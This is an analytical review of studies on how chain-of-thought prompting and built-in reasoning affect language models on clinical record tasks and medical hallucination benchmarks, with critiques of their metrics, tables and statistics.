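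The CoT prompt lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini-2.5-flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, all from starting scores of about 44. The largest gain was 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues then wrote four more pairs of prompts for each task and tested them on four models. CoT lowered the scores with every pair, by 2 to 3 points on average, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

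They also conclude that weaker models lose a larger share of their score. The top fifth of models lost 5.8% and the bottom fifth lost 9.9%. The paper reports a nearly perfect linear relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.973, but the line is fitted to only five group averages. Individual models vary far more; one in the top group lost 16%, while several in the bottom group gained. The bottom group also lost fewer points than the top group (under 2, against 2.4), because its scores were low to begin with.

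### Built-in thinking and the added prompt

DeepSeek trained R1 to write a trace before every answer. Wu and colleagues don't state whether R1 still did so when the prompt forbade explanations, but their list of Qwen3 models makes it very likely. Most of these models appear twice, with thinking mode on and off, and each version received both prompts, so the prompt varied separately from the model's own thinking. R1's loss of 2.1 points is therefore best read as the effect of asking a model that already thinks to reason again in its reply.

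The paired Qwen3 entries also provide a matched comparison of thinking itself, on the same weights and the same 87 tasks:

| Qwen3 parameters | Answer-only prompt, thinking off → on | CoT prompt, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.9 → 40.0 | 33.3 → 37.1 |
| 14 billion | 36.8 → 40.2 | 34.6 → 37.1 |
| 30 billion | 36.2 → 40.9 | 36.9 → 39.4 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 → 41.0 | 32.8 → 34.5 |
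| 235 billion | 39.2 → 41.6 | 38.0 → 40.1 |

Thinking raised the score at every size and under both prompts, and three smaller Qwen3 models gained about as much. At each of the five sizes in the table, the model scored highest with thinking on and no request for steps. So a paper that people cite against step-by-step reasoning in medicine contains some of the best evidence that built-in thinking helps with patient records. Its headline result is about asking for steps in the prompt, so it would be a mistake to apply it to reasoning models in general. However, all of this favourable evidence comes from one family of models, which may have learned to rely on thinking mode.

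Reasoning-trained versions of other models did no better than the originals. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces scored 39.8, and the ordinary Llama 3.3 of the same size scored 39.9. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored about three points below Llama 3.1 here, although it had gained six points over that model on exam questions.

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that thinking also did little to help Qwen3 models assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases to German tumour diagnoses. Switching thinking on often lowered the share of exactly correct codes, although it slightly raised the share of partly correct ones. In some cases it also produced more codes that don't exist. Because answers took more than 100 times as long with thinking on, the comparison covers only a tenth of the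 test data. A model can perhaps reason its way to the right group of tumours, but it has to remember the exact code.

### Unreadable answers and word overlap

Some low scores may reflect problems with answer format rather than misread records. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored about 10 under either prompt, while Phi-4, the non-reasoning model it was built on, scored 36 when it answered directly. The scoring program probably often failed to find an answer in the format it expected, since extra training is unlikely to have destroyed that much medical ability. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 may have had the same problem. The CoT prompt lowered its score by about 6.5 points whether thinking was on or off, at least twice the drop of any other model in the table.

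*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the 87 tasks, reports that several smaller and medical models gave fewer valid responses, which lowered their scores. Putting five solved examples in the prompt improved the scores of 91 of the 95 models and raised DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 51.4, a much larger change than CoT made in either direction. Examples show a model the required format and the rules for labelling, such as whether a suspected disease counts as a diagnosis. Many low scores on these tasks may therefore occur because prompts without examples don't make the format and rules clear.

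Even a modest rate of unreadable replies could matter. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points with CoT, or 8% of its score, which is what it would have lost if 8% of its CoT replies had been unreadable and the rest exactly as good as its direct answers. Wu and colleagues limited their analysis of medical concepts to models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time, and the CoT penalty remained. But a model could pass that threshold and still lose 8% to formatting. Comparing the two prompts only on items where both replies were readable would better show how much CoT harms the answers themselves.

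Scoring free text is a smaller problem. ROUGE scores question answering and summarization by counting the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference. A model that says "kidney failure" where the reference has "renal failure" loses credit, and a CoT prompt may well change how a model phrases its final answer. The other six types of task don't use ROUGE. Classification requires the right label, and extraction requires the right item with all its attributes, such as whether a symptom is past or present. Differences in phrasing could explain some of the fall in the overall score, but not the losses on tasks where the model chooses between fixed labels.

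### Longer traces and worse answers

Wu and colleagues found that the CoT penalty grows with the length of the trace. For four models, they sorted the items in each task by trace word count, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared the two prompts on the same items within each group. GPT-4o's loss grew from about 5% in the group with the shortest traces to about 15% in the group with the longest. For Me-LLaMA, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

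Comparing the same items matters because harder items tend to produce longer traces. Direct-answer scores fell much less from the group with the shortest traces to the group with the longest, so general difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. This doesn't show that length causes errors, however. Some items may be easy to answer at a glance but hard to explain. A model may also misread a value early on and then write more because the rest of the record doesn't fit, in which case the error caused the length.

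In *BRIDGE*, Wu and colleagues found the opposite relationship across models. Among larger models released since the start of 2025, those with longer outputs did better at classifying English records. The two findings are compatible because recent reasoning models write a lot and are good at these tasks, while each model tends to write most where it does worst. Neither finding shows what would happen if one model wrote more or less about the same record.

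Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, came closer to testing the effect of intermediate steps by varying how much a model could think. Basu asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 301 questions that clinicians had written about patient records from Stanford, and sorted the questions by how many steps an answer needs. A one-step question might ask for the patient's allergies, and a four-step question for a summary of every specialist's advice and what nobody had followed up. When the model answered without thinking, its accuracy fell from 30.6% on one-step questions to 17.6% on four-step ones.

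If written steps work by dividing a hard question into easier ones, they should help most with the four-step questions. Basu tried ordinary extended thinking, a thinking budget five times as large, and a prompt with four prescribed steps. None significantly reduced the decline in accuracy from simple to complex questions, but he tested so few questions that he could have missed a moderate benefit. Claude used more thinking tokens on questions that needed more steps (correlation 0.31), which supports the suspicion that difficulty explains part of the link between long traces and wrong answers.

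### Concepts and errors in the traces

A trace can differ from the record, so Wu and colleagues used a program to extract the medical concepts from both and compare them. *Overlap* is the number of concepts found in both divided by the number found in either. *Coverage* is the share of the record's concepts that the trace mentions. If a record contains ten concepts and the trace mentions eight of them plus four others, the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57, and the coverage is 0.8. Models did better, and lost less from the CoT prompt, when either measure was higher.

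Wu and colleagues infer that staying close to the record makes step-by-step reasoning more reliable. That is plausible, but direct answers also improved as overlap rose. Those answers were produced without the trace, so items with high overlap must have been easier anyway. Overlap also tends to fall as a trace gets longer and brings in new concepts, so trace length could partly explain the result. An experimenter could separate the effects of overlap and length by making a model quote the record while keeping the word count fixed.

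To see what goes wrong inside the traces, Wu and colleagues had o3 read those of four models on three difficult tasks, one predicting death in hospital and two making a diagnosis. o3 looked for hallucinations, for omissions of important facts and for reasoning that was incomplete:

| Share of traces with | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 27.5% |
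| Omission | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 96.8% |

A clinician reviewed a random sample of 200 and agreed with about 97% of the hallucinations that o3 had flagged. This percentage doesn't measure how many o3 missed. The table also doesn't show that steps increase hallucination, because Wu and colleagues have no equivalent figures for direct answers. A direct answer may be a single label, which leaves hardly any room for invention. Basu includes a small comparison with and without steps, from an early run on 22 three-step questions. With steps, hallucinations fell from 13 to 10 and correct answers rose from 5 to 7, but omissions rose from 3 to 5. These differences are far too small to support a conclusion.

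Intermediate steps can introduce errors when a model extracts information from a clinical note. In an invented example, a clinic letter reads "Asthma since childhood, migraine. Takes salbutamol and metformin." and the task is to list the diagnoses it documents. A model that answers directly might copy the correct list, asthma and migraine, while one that works in steps might note that metformin is a diabetes drug, infer that the patient has type 2 diabetes and add it to the list. But doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, so the letter doesn't support the inference.

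Extraction scores usually combine precision, the share of listed items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the model listed. The extra diagnosis leaves recall at 1 but lowers precision to 2/3:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{2}{3}\times 1}{\frac{2}{3}+1}=0.8$$

The direct answer scores 1. In an exam question about the same patient, inferring diabetes from metformin would probably have helped, because exam writers include a drug list deliberately. Training on such questions could teach a model a habit that lowers its scores on patient records. The clinician who reviewed the traces in Wu and colleagues' study saw a related error, in which models treated a patient's past condition as current.

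### Notes written from a conversation

Doctors commonly record a visit in a SOAP note, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three recent models write SOAP notes from 326 conversations, both with and without their built-in reasoning. Neither condition used a CoT prompt, so the comparison is as well matched as the Qwen3 one. Faisal instructed the models to use only what the conversation states and to infer nothing, which would rule out inferring diabetes from a mention of metformin.

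The conversations didn't involve real patients. Of the 326, 250 were synthetic, 66 came from role-played visits and 10 from mock consultations. Faisal compared each note with a reference note on seven automatic measures of similarity. Two language models also graded the notes from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. In the table, each of the three sources counts equally:

| Model, reasoning off → on | Automatic score (0 to 1) | GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Gemma-4-E4B as judge |
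|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 → 0.454 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 → 0.500 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 → 0.494 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

Only GPT-5.4 scored much lower with reasoning on. The other two models' scores barely changed, and the Gemma judge rated both slightly higher. Faisal also tested retrieval, which showed the model one similar conversation and its finished note as an example of style. This raised every model's automatic score a little and reduced GPT-5.4's drop from reasoning to 0.49 with one judge and 0.66 with the other.

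Faisal's explanation is that writing a SOAP note depends more on compressing the facts and keeping to the format than on deliberation. If that were the main reason, DeepSeek and Gemma should have lost quality too, so the cause seems specific to GPT-5.4. On the ten mock consultations, the average grade GPT-5.4 mini gave GPT-5.4 fell from 4.1 to 2.5. That average would result if half the notes got a 4 and half got a 1. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4's automatic score also became about four times as wide with reasoning on, while the other models' intervals hardly changed. Both results suggest a minority of very bad notes, perhaps empty or cut off, more than a slight decline in all of them. Faisal doesn't report how many notes were incomplete.

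Weighting the sources equally also enlarges the effect, because ten conversations then make up a third of the average. If every conversation counts equally, GPT-5.4's loss, as scored by GPT-5.4 mini, is about 0.4 points instead of 0.8. That is still a noticeable decline, and a clinic that uses GPT-5.4 for its notes has good reason to test it with reasoning off. But the study doesn't establish that reasoning makes models worse at writing notes in general.

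### Questions about discharge summaries

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, tested CoT prompts on 962 questions about discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They used five small open models and two versions of the prompt. One told the model to extract the evidence from the summary and then answer. The other told it to answer first and explain afterwards. GPT-4o judged whether each answer agreed with the reference:

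| Model | No CoT | Evidence first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76.9% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 86.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between subsets of the questions. Asking for evidence first lowered four of the five scores. The two clearest gains, for DeepSeek's model and Qwen3, came from asking for the answer first, and an explanation that follows the answer can't have helped to produce it. These are also the two models that can think before they reply, so their built-in traces may have caused the gains. But without a CoT prompt, DeepSeek's model, a Llama 3.1 trained on R1's traces, scored 12 points below the ordinary Llama 3.1.

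Liao and colleagues had more success by asking a model to check its finished answer. If the model found an error in its first reply, it wrote a new one, using a good answer to a similar case as a guide. It kept the new reply unless that looked worse. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9% for DeepSeek's model and from 88.7% to 92.6% for Qwen2.5, but BioMistral's accuracy fell by three points because it could hardly follow the instructions. The good example alone can't explain the gains, because showing one without any checking didn't help either of the models that improved. The instruction to keep the corrected answer to two or three sentences may have contributed.

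## Tests built to catch invented facts

Liao and colleagues asked questions that could be answered from a discharge summary. Many medical questions come without such a document, and a model that doesn't know the answer may invent one. Some tests provoke this by asking for facts that a model is unlikely to know, and others by including a false statement in the question. Intermediate steps seem to help much more in some of these tests than in others.

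### A step-by-step prompt on seven tasks

The strongest published evidence that intermediate steps reduce hallucination comes from a prompting study, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025). It tested 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialized for medicine, on seven tasks, with and without a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt.

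The tasks come from Med-HALT, a benchmark that Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu published in 2023. Three of them test reasoning. In one, the model sees an exam question with a randomly chosen option presented as correct, and has to judge whether it is. In another, none of the options is right, and the model has to recognize that. In the third, the question is nonsensical, and the model has to identify it as fake. The other four tasks test memory of the medical literature. For example, the model gets a paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and has to give the title.

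The study counts a reply as free of hallucination when it matches the known answer. This measure is closer to accuracy than its name suggests, because a model that picks the wrong antibiotic counts as hallucinating even if it only misjudged a real drug. An earlier version of the study also used a program to rate how similar in meaning each reply was to the correct answer. The match with the known answer is the more useful score, because such programs can rate a statement and its denial as very similar.

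Adding the CoT prompt significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. Because running many comparisons can produce significant differences by chance, Kim and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5% of the significant results. With the prompt, hallucination-free answers from Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro, one of the best models, rose from 87.6% to over 97%, a drop of at least three-quarters in hallucinated answers.

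The 86.4% measures how often the prompt helped, not how much. It can't come from one comparison per model per task, because that would make 77 comparisons, and no whole number out of 77 gives 86.4%, although 19 out of 22 does. If the comparisons pooled several tasks, the total could hide tasks where the steps made no difference.

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini-2.5 Pro's thinking, so the model presumably wrote a reasoning trace even without a prompt asking for steps. Its gain came from adding a step-by-step prompt to a reasoning model, the same change that lowered most reasoning models' scores in Wu and colleagues' tests on patient records. The results may differ because Med-HALT's reasoning questions contain traps that a model can catch by rechecking the question, while copying a diagnosis from a note rarely requires that check.

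Kim and colleagues conclude that written steps let a model verify its own work, but comparing replies with and without a prompt can't establish this. The prompt might also have helped by adding computation, or by making the models more cautious, which alone would raise their scores on fake questions. Self-checking is also a poor explanation for the memory tasks, because checking can't produce the title of a numbered paper that the model hasn't memorized. A direct test would be to delete the passages where a model revisits an earlier point and see whether the errors return.

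Self-verification also requires a model to recognize false medical statements. *MedHallu* (2025) tests this ability on 10,000 questions paired with hallucinated answers. The tested models had particular trouble with false answers close in meaning to the true one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* now lists the detection task as saturated, meaning leading models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Models can evidently spot many false statements in answers supplied to them. Liao and colleagues' experiment, in which two models improved after being explicitly told to check their answers, is better evidence that models can spot false statements in their own output.

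Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning, such as confusing the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. If they were right, better reasoning could remove most of these errors, but they had to infer the cause of each one from the output. The choice of tasks may also have raised the figure. In the earlier version of the study, physicians marked up replies about cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and one of the three tasks was to put events in chronological order. If the current figure comes from the same exercise, timing errors were bound to be common.

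General-purpose models gave hallucination-free answers more often than medical models did, with medians of 76.6% and 51.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning ability that models develop in broad training. Size could also explain much of it, because most medical models are far smaller than Gemini-2.5 Pro.

### False details planted in the case

Med-HALT mostly looks for falsehoods that a model produces itself. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar et al., 2025) tests how models respond to a falsehood already in the prompt. The researchers wrote 300 vignettes that each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. For the woman with the swollen calf, they might have added "a positive Merrow sign", which doesn't exist. A model fails if it elaborates on the fabricated detail, for instance by explaining that a positive Merrow sign points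 to a clot.

Six models answered every case under three conditions, for a total of 5,400 replies. Without a warning, they elaborated on the false detail in roughly 50% to 82% of cases. Prompting the models to rely on validated clinical information and admit uncertainty cut the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, made no significant difference, so that randomness does not explain the failures.

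GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, accepted the fewest planted details. A DeepSeek model trained on R1's traces did worst, accepting over 80% of them, according to Medical Economics' (2025) coverage of the same study. The two models are unrelated, so the comparison is weak evidence that the traces caused the difference, but the DeepSeek result shows that a model can write out steps and still accept most planted details.

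The same group then tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced its rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 can answer with or without thinking, and the abstract doesn't specify which setting the study used, so we can't attribute the higher rate to intermediate steps.

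The warning removed 57% of GPT-4o's errors and 88% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 must therefore have been able to avoid most of its fabrications, but didn't do so by default. A model that has learned to cooperate with its user may accept whatever the user reports as true. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily change that, because a model can reason for a thousand tokens about what a Merrow sign implies without checking whether the sign exists.

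Every vignette contained a fabrication, so the test can't show whether the warning also makes models reject real findings. A model that refused to comment on any unfamiliar finding would score perfectly but be useless for patients with rare diseases. A fairer test would mix the invented signs with real but obscure ones and count how often models accept the invented signs or reject the real ones.

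A larger test set shows that the hallucination rate depends on how hallucination is defined. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant falsehoods in medical conversations and to write misleading questions about case reports. Sixty physicians checked the results. One question asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist. In another example, a patient reports severe chest pain and sweating, a reply blames stress, and the patient then asks how best to rest.

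Each of the 4,695 test cases has a list of about four requirements, and the hallucination rate is the share of these requirements that a reply fails. Claude-4-Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 29.1%, and the highest was 59.0%. For the CRHI question, a reply must reject the index, avoid inventing values for it, and discuss the patient's kidney function. A reply that rejects the index but never mentions the kidneys gets a hallucination rate of 33% without inventing anything. Some of the 29.1% may therefore be omissions, which should be counted separately, as Jiang and colleagues argued.

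### What OpenAI reports about thinking on and off

The conversations in MHB come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. OpenAI has used difficult HealthBench conversations to measure hallucination in its own models, and found less of it with thinking on. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* gives the rate as 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5 with thinking on. With thinking off, GPT-5's rate was about a quarter of GPT-4o's, or roughly 4%.

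On these figures, thinking removed more than half of the errors that GPT-5 would otherwise have made. But most of the improvement over GPT-4o came without thinking. The rate fell by about 12 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with thinking off, and by only about two more with thinking on. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) also gives a rate of 12.9% for o3, a reasoning model. GPT-5 without thinking made less than a third as many errors as o3, so whatever OpenAI changed between the two models mattered more than the presence of a trace.

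These are a developer's results for its own models on its own test, and the comparison may not isolate the effect of thinking. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the version in ChatGPT as a fast model and a separate thinking model, with a router that chooses between them. Turning thinking off may therefore also have meant switching to a model with different weights.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss avoids that problem by varying only the reasoning effort. The larger model's overall HealthBench score rose from about 53% at low effort to about 58% at high effort. But HealthBench also rewards completeness and clear communication, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean the model invented fewer facts.

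### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Advocates of the opposite view, that reasoning training makes hallucination worse, often cite another OpenAI document. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, but it also gave more correct answers. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% without a definite answer and o3 left only 8%, so o3 may have known slightly more but guessed much more often. All three models write reasoning traces, so the table doesn't compare models with and without them, and nothing in it concerns medicine.

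*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) provides a better comparison. It collects questions that a model should decline to answer because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, or a necessary fact is missing. Some are patient cases with too little information for a diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues compared open models trained to reason with related models that lacked this training, and found that the training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, which this training focuses on.

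The reward used in training probably contributes to this. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. Med-HALT's original scoring rule takes away a quarter of a point for each error. If $p$ is the chance that a guess is right, the expected score is

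$$p-0.25(1-p)=1.25p-0.25,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.2. Even this penalty makes it worthwhile to guess at random among four options. If a wrong medical answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should abstain unless it is at least 80% sure. Very few tests or training rewards are that strict.

If the reward causes the guessing, a different reward should make a reasoning model guess less, even if it still writes out its steps. Results from later models support this. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it abstained on 52%.

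Two more recent Google models show a similar change. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions, some about health. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 54% correctly, and on 88% of the rest it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, answered almost the same number correctly but gave a wrong answer on only 50% of the rest. Users can't turn thinking off in either model, so the difference must come from something other than the presence of steps.

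The format of a question can have a similar effect to the reward. *MedHallu* reports that models detected hallucinations with greater precision when "not sure" was an available reply, meaning a smaller share of the answers they flagged were false alarms. Hospitals can easily add this option, but they would also need to count how often a model uses it on questions it could have answered, since too many abstentions would leave doctors doing the work themselves.

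### Claims, answers and cases

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and these studies divide by different things. The *GPT-5 System Card* gives two rates for the same models on a sample of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, with web browsing available. A grading model checked the claims in each answer:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
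| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The reasoning model o3 hallucinated in a slightly smaller share of its claims than GPT-4o, but in a slightly larger share of its answers, so which model looks better depends on the measure. GPT-5's thinking model hallucinated much less than its fast model on both measures. The results cover all kinds of subjects, so they don't show how often the models hallucinate about health in particular.

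Length connects the two rates. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That sounds much safer than Omar and colleagues' 66%. But if a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one hallucination is

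$$1-(1-0.0147)^{30}\approx 0.36.$$

Errors in real notes tend to cluster, so the true share of affected notes would be lower. Even so, a model that writes longer answers can make fewer errors per claim and still have errors in more of its answers. This may happen with reasoning models if their answers are longer.

Counting cases with at least one invented finding can also make a model look worse for listing more findings, but this doesn't explain every bad result. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* describes a test in which models interpreted X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound images. GPT-5 reported at least one hallucinated finding in 60% of examinations, compared with 46.8% for the older GPT-4V. Omissions also rose from 16.2% to 22.2%, so GPT-5 wasn't simply listing more findings. On CT scans, its accuracy in naming the disease fell from 36.4% to 30.1%. If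 a model misreads a scan, every later step starts from the wrong finding, and reasoning about the text can't correct it.

A model with access to a reliable source can look up facts that it can't work out by reasoning, such as the title of a numbered paper. Kim and colleagues describe a method called Chain-of-Knowledge, which compares the model's written steps with outside sources and corrects them before the model answers. Its developers reported accuracy 4.9% higher on average than with ordinary CoT, on questions from medicine and other fields. The written steps are useful here because a program can look up the claim in each one. Retrieval can introduce errors if it finds a poor source, and Kim and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest that it helps less when a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved information with what it has learned.

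The studies differ most in where the falsehood starts. OpenAI's HealthBench figures mainly cover errors that the model introduces, while Omar and colleagues count how often it accepts an error from someone else. A model could easily improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Reasoning gives it a chance to correct a draft that conflicts with what it learned in training. That may help less with a false detail in the patient's history, because most such details are true and the person who wrote them is usually treated as an authority.

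Planted details are also easier to catch in one respect than errors in real records, because a model with enough medical knowledge can recognize that the Merrow sign doesn't exist. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers planned to use the method on real, de-identified patient records. Errors in those records are often ordinary statements, such as a penicillin allergy copied into the wrong patient's chart. Neither a long trace nor a warning to use validated information would reveal that error unless something else in the record contradicted it.

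## Expert grading of the written steps

A reader of a model's trace may find a false step behind a correct answer, as in the run that treated a normal chest X-ray as proof of an embolism. The reader may also find that a wrong answer followed mostly sound medical reasoning with one poor choice.

### Who grades, and against what

Physicians can mark faults from their own knowledge, but this is slow, so their studies tend to be small. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, gave four models 130 questions from a Chinese examination for senior eye doctors. Two ophthalmologists separately assigned each reasoning error a cause from a fixed list. Two graders can agree often just by chance, especially if they both use one label most of the time, so studies report Cohen's kappa:

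$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The ophthalmologists' kappa was 0.885, which is very high.

High agreement on the cause of an error doesn't prove that there was an error. In one question, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o1 chose an MRI scan to tell two conditions apart, while the answer key listed a blood test and an ultrasound. Xu and colleagues concede that MRI would also work and is not the first choice because it costs more. The ophthalmologists also can't have read o1's raw trace, which OpenAI withholds, so for that model they graded an explanation instead.

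Other studies use a language model as the judge and give it a reference to compare the steps with. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, did this for 7,031 questions about medical images. Each model had to write its trace in three parts: what the image shows, the relevant medical knowledge, and the reasoning that connects them. The judge, a Qwen model, marked each part as hallucinated or not. Two people with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the data as a check:

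| Label | Agreement between the two people (kappa) | Agreement between person and judge (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 96.2% (0.919) | 94.0% (0.872) |
| Visual part | 93.2% (0.861) | 91.7% (0.831) |
| Knowledge part | 91.5% (0.822) | 89.7% (0.785) |
| Reasoning part | 91.0% (0.820) | 90.3% (0.805) |

The judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. But the figures for the reasoning part imply a chance agreement of about 0.5, so roughly half the reasoning in the checked sample was labelled as hallucinated. The average across the whole benchmark was about 10% hallucinated. At that rate, chance agreement would be about 0.82, and the same 90.3% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.46. The sample may have been deliberately chosen to include more errors, but then the table is weak evidence of how reliable the judge is when errors are rare.

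The references have a weakness too. Another Qwen model wrote them, and the judge kept those that had all three parts and supported the correct answer, but didn't test whether each step was true. A reference that reached the right answer through a false statement could pass, and the judge might then mark a model's true statement as a hallucination.

### Seven wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, looked closely at one reasoning model's mistakes. They gave DeepSeek-R1 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions, and it answered 93 correctly. One clinician then reviewed the traces behind the seven errors:

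| Case | What the trace got right | R1's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby vomiting bile | The correct option itself | Blocked duodenum | Misplaced pancreatic tissue |
| Respiratory failure after surgery | Risk factors for a clot | Pulmonary hypertension | Thromboembolism |
| Painful leg | Artery blocked by a clot | Surgery | Heparin, a blood thinner |
| Blistering rash | Porphyria cutanea tarda | Hydroxychloroquine | Removing blood |
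| Enzyme question | Hexokinase | High maximum rate | Low maximum rate |
| Infant with a heart murmur | A fetal vessel that had stayed open | Surgery | Indomethacin |
| Flushing and itching | Niacin as the cause | Change the drug | Ibuprofen |

In five of the seven cases, the trace had the correct disease, drug reaction or enzyme, but the final choice was wrong. Four of those five choices were about treatment. For the painful leg, R1 identified the emergency and the probable source of the clot, but recommended the definitive operation instead of the immediate next step, which the question called for. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in eye disease, where the two most common errors on management questions were misinterpreting medical data and choosing interventions that aren't first-line.

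Moëll and colleagues sort the seven errors into six types. Two are misapplied protocols, and the other five are anchoring, confusing a cause with its consequence, over-interpreting a laboratory value, confusing two forms of an enzyme, and over-investigating. These labels are less reliable than the table of answers. The paper classes the error in the vomiting baby case as anchoring on a blocked duodenum, but also reports that R1's trace settled on the correct option before the model output a different one. It also contradicts itself on the niacin trace, describing it in one place as correctly identifying the drug as the cause and ruling out a tumour, and in another as wrongly identifying a rare tumour as the cause. A second clinician might have caught this contradiction, and the paper lists its single expert grader as a limitation.

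Traces that ended in a wrong answer averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for correct ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the length as a warning, with 5,000 characters as a practical threshold. If lengths in both groups were normally distributed, about 24 of the 93 correct traces and five of the seven wrong ones would exceed that threshold, so more than four in five warnings would be false alarms. This is a rough estimate because the real distribution is probably skewed. Because the threshold is based on only seven errors, it needs testing on new questions before anyone relies on it.

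The team also gave GPT-4o the seven questions R1 had failed and prompted it to reason before answering. It answered six correctly, and the physician who read its reasoning found it clinically sound in all six. The questions were selected because R1 failed them, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better model. But GPT-4o repeated only the niacin error, which is evidence against the paper's suggestion that its error types capture general weaknesses of language models.

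Moëll and colleagues judge the reasoning behind R1's 93 correct answers to be sound and describe four of these cases in detail, but they don't report how many of the answers rested on a wrong step.

### Correct answers after a faulty step

The figures in *ClinHallu* allow a minimum estimate. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% correctly, but the judge found a hallucination in 47.8% of its image descriptions. Even if every wrong answer came with a faulty description, that would account for only 21.4% of the questions. The remaining faulty descriptions must have come before correct answers:

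$$\frac{0.478-0.214}{0.786}\approx 0.34$$

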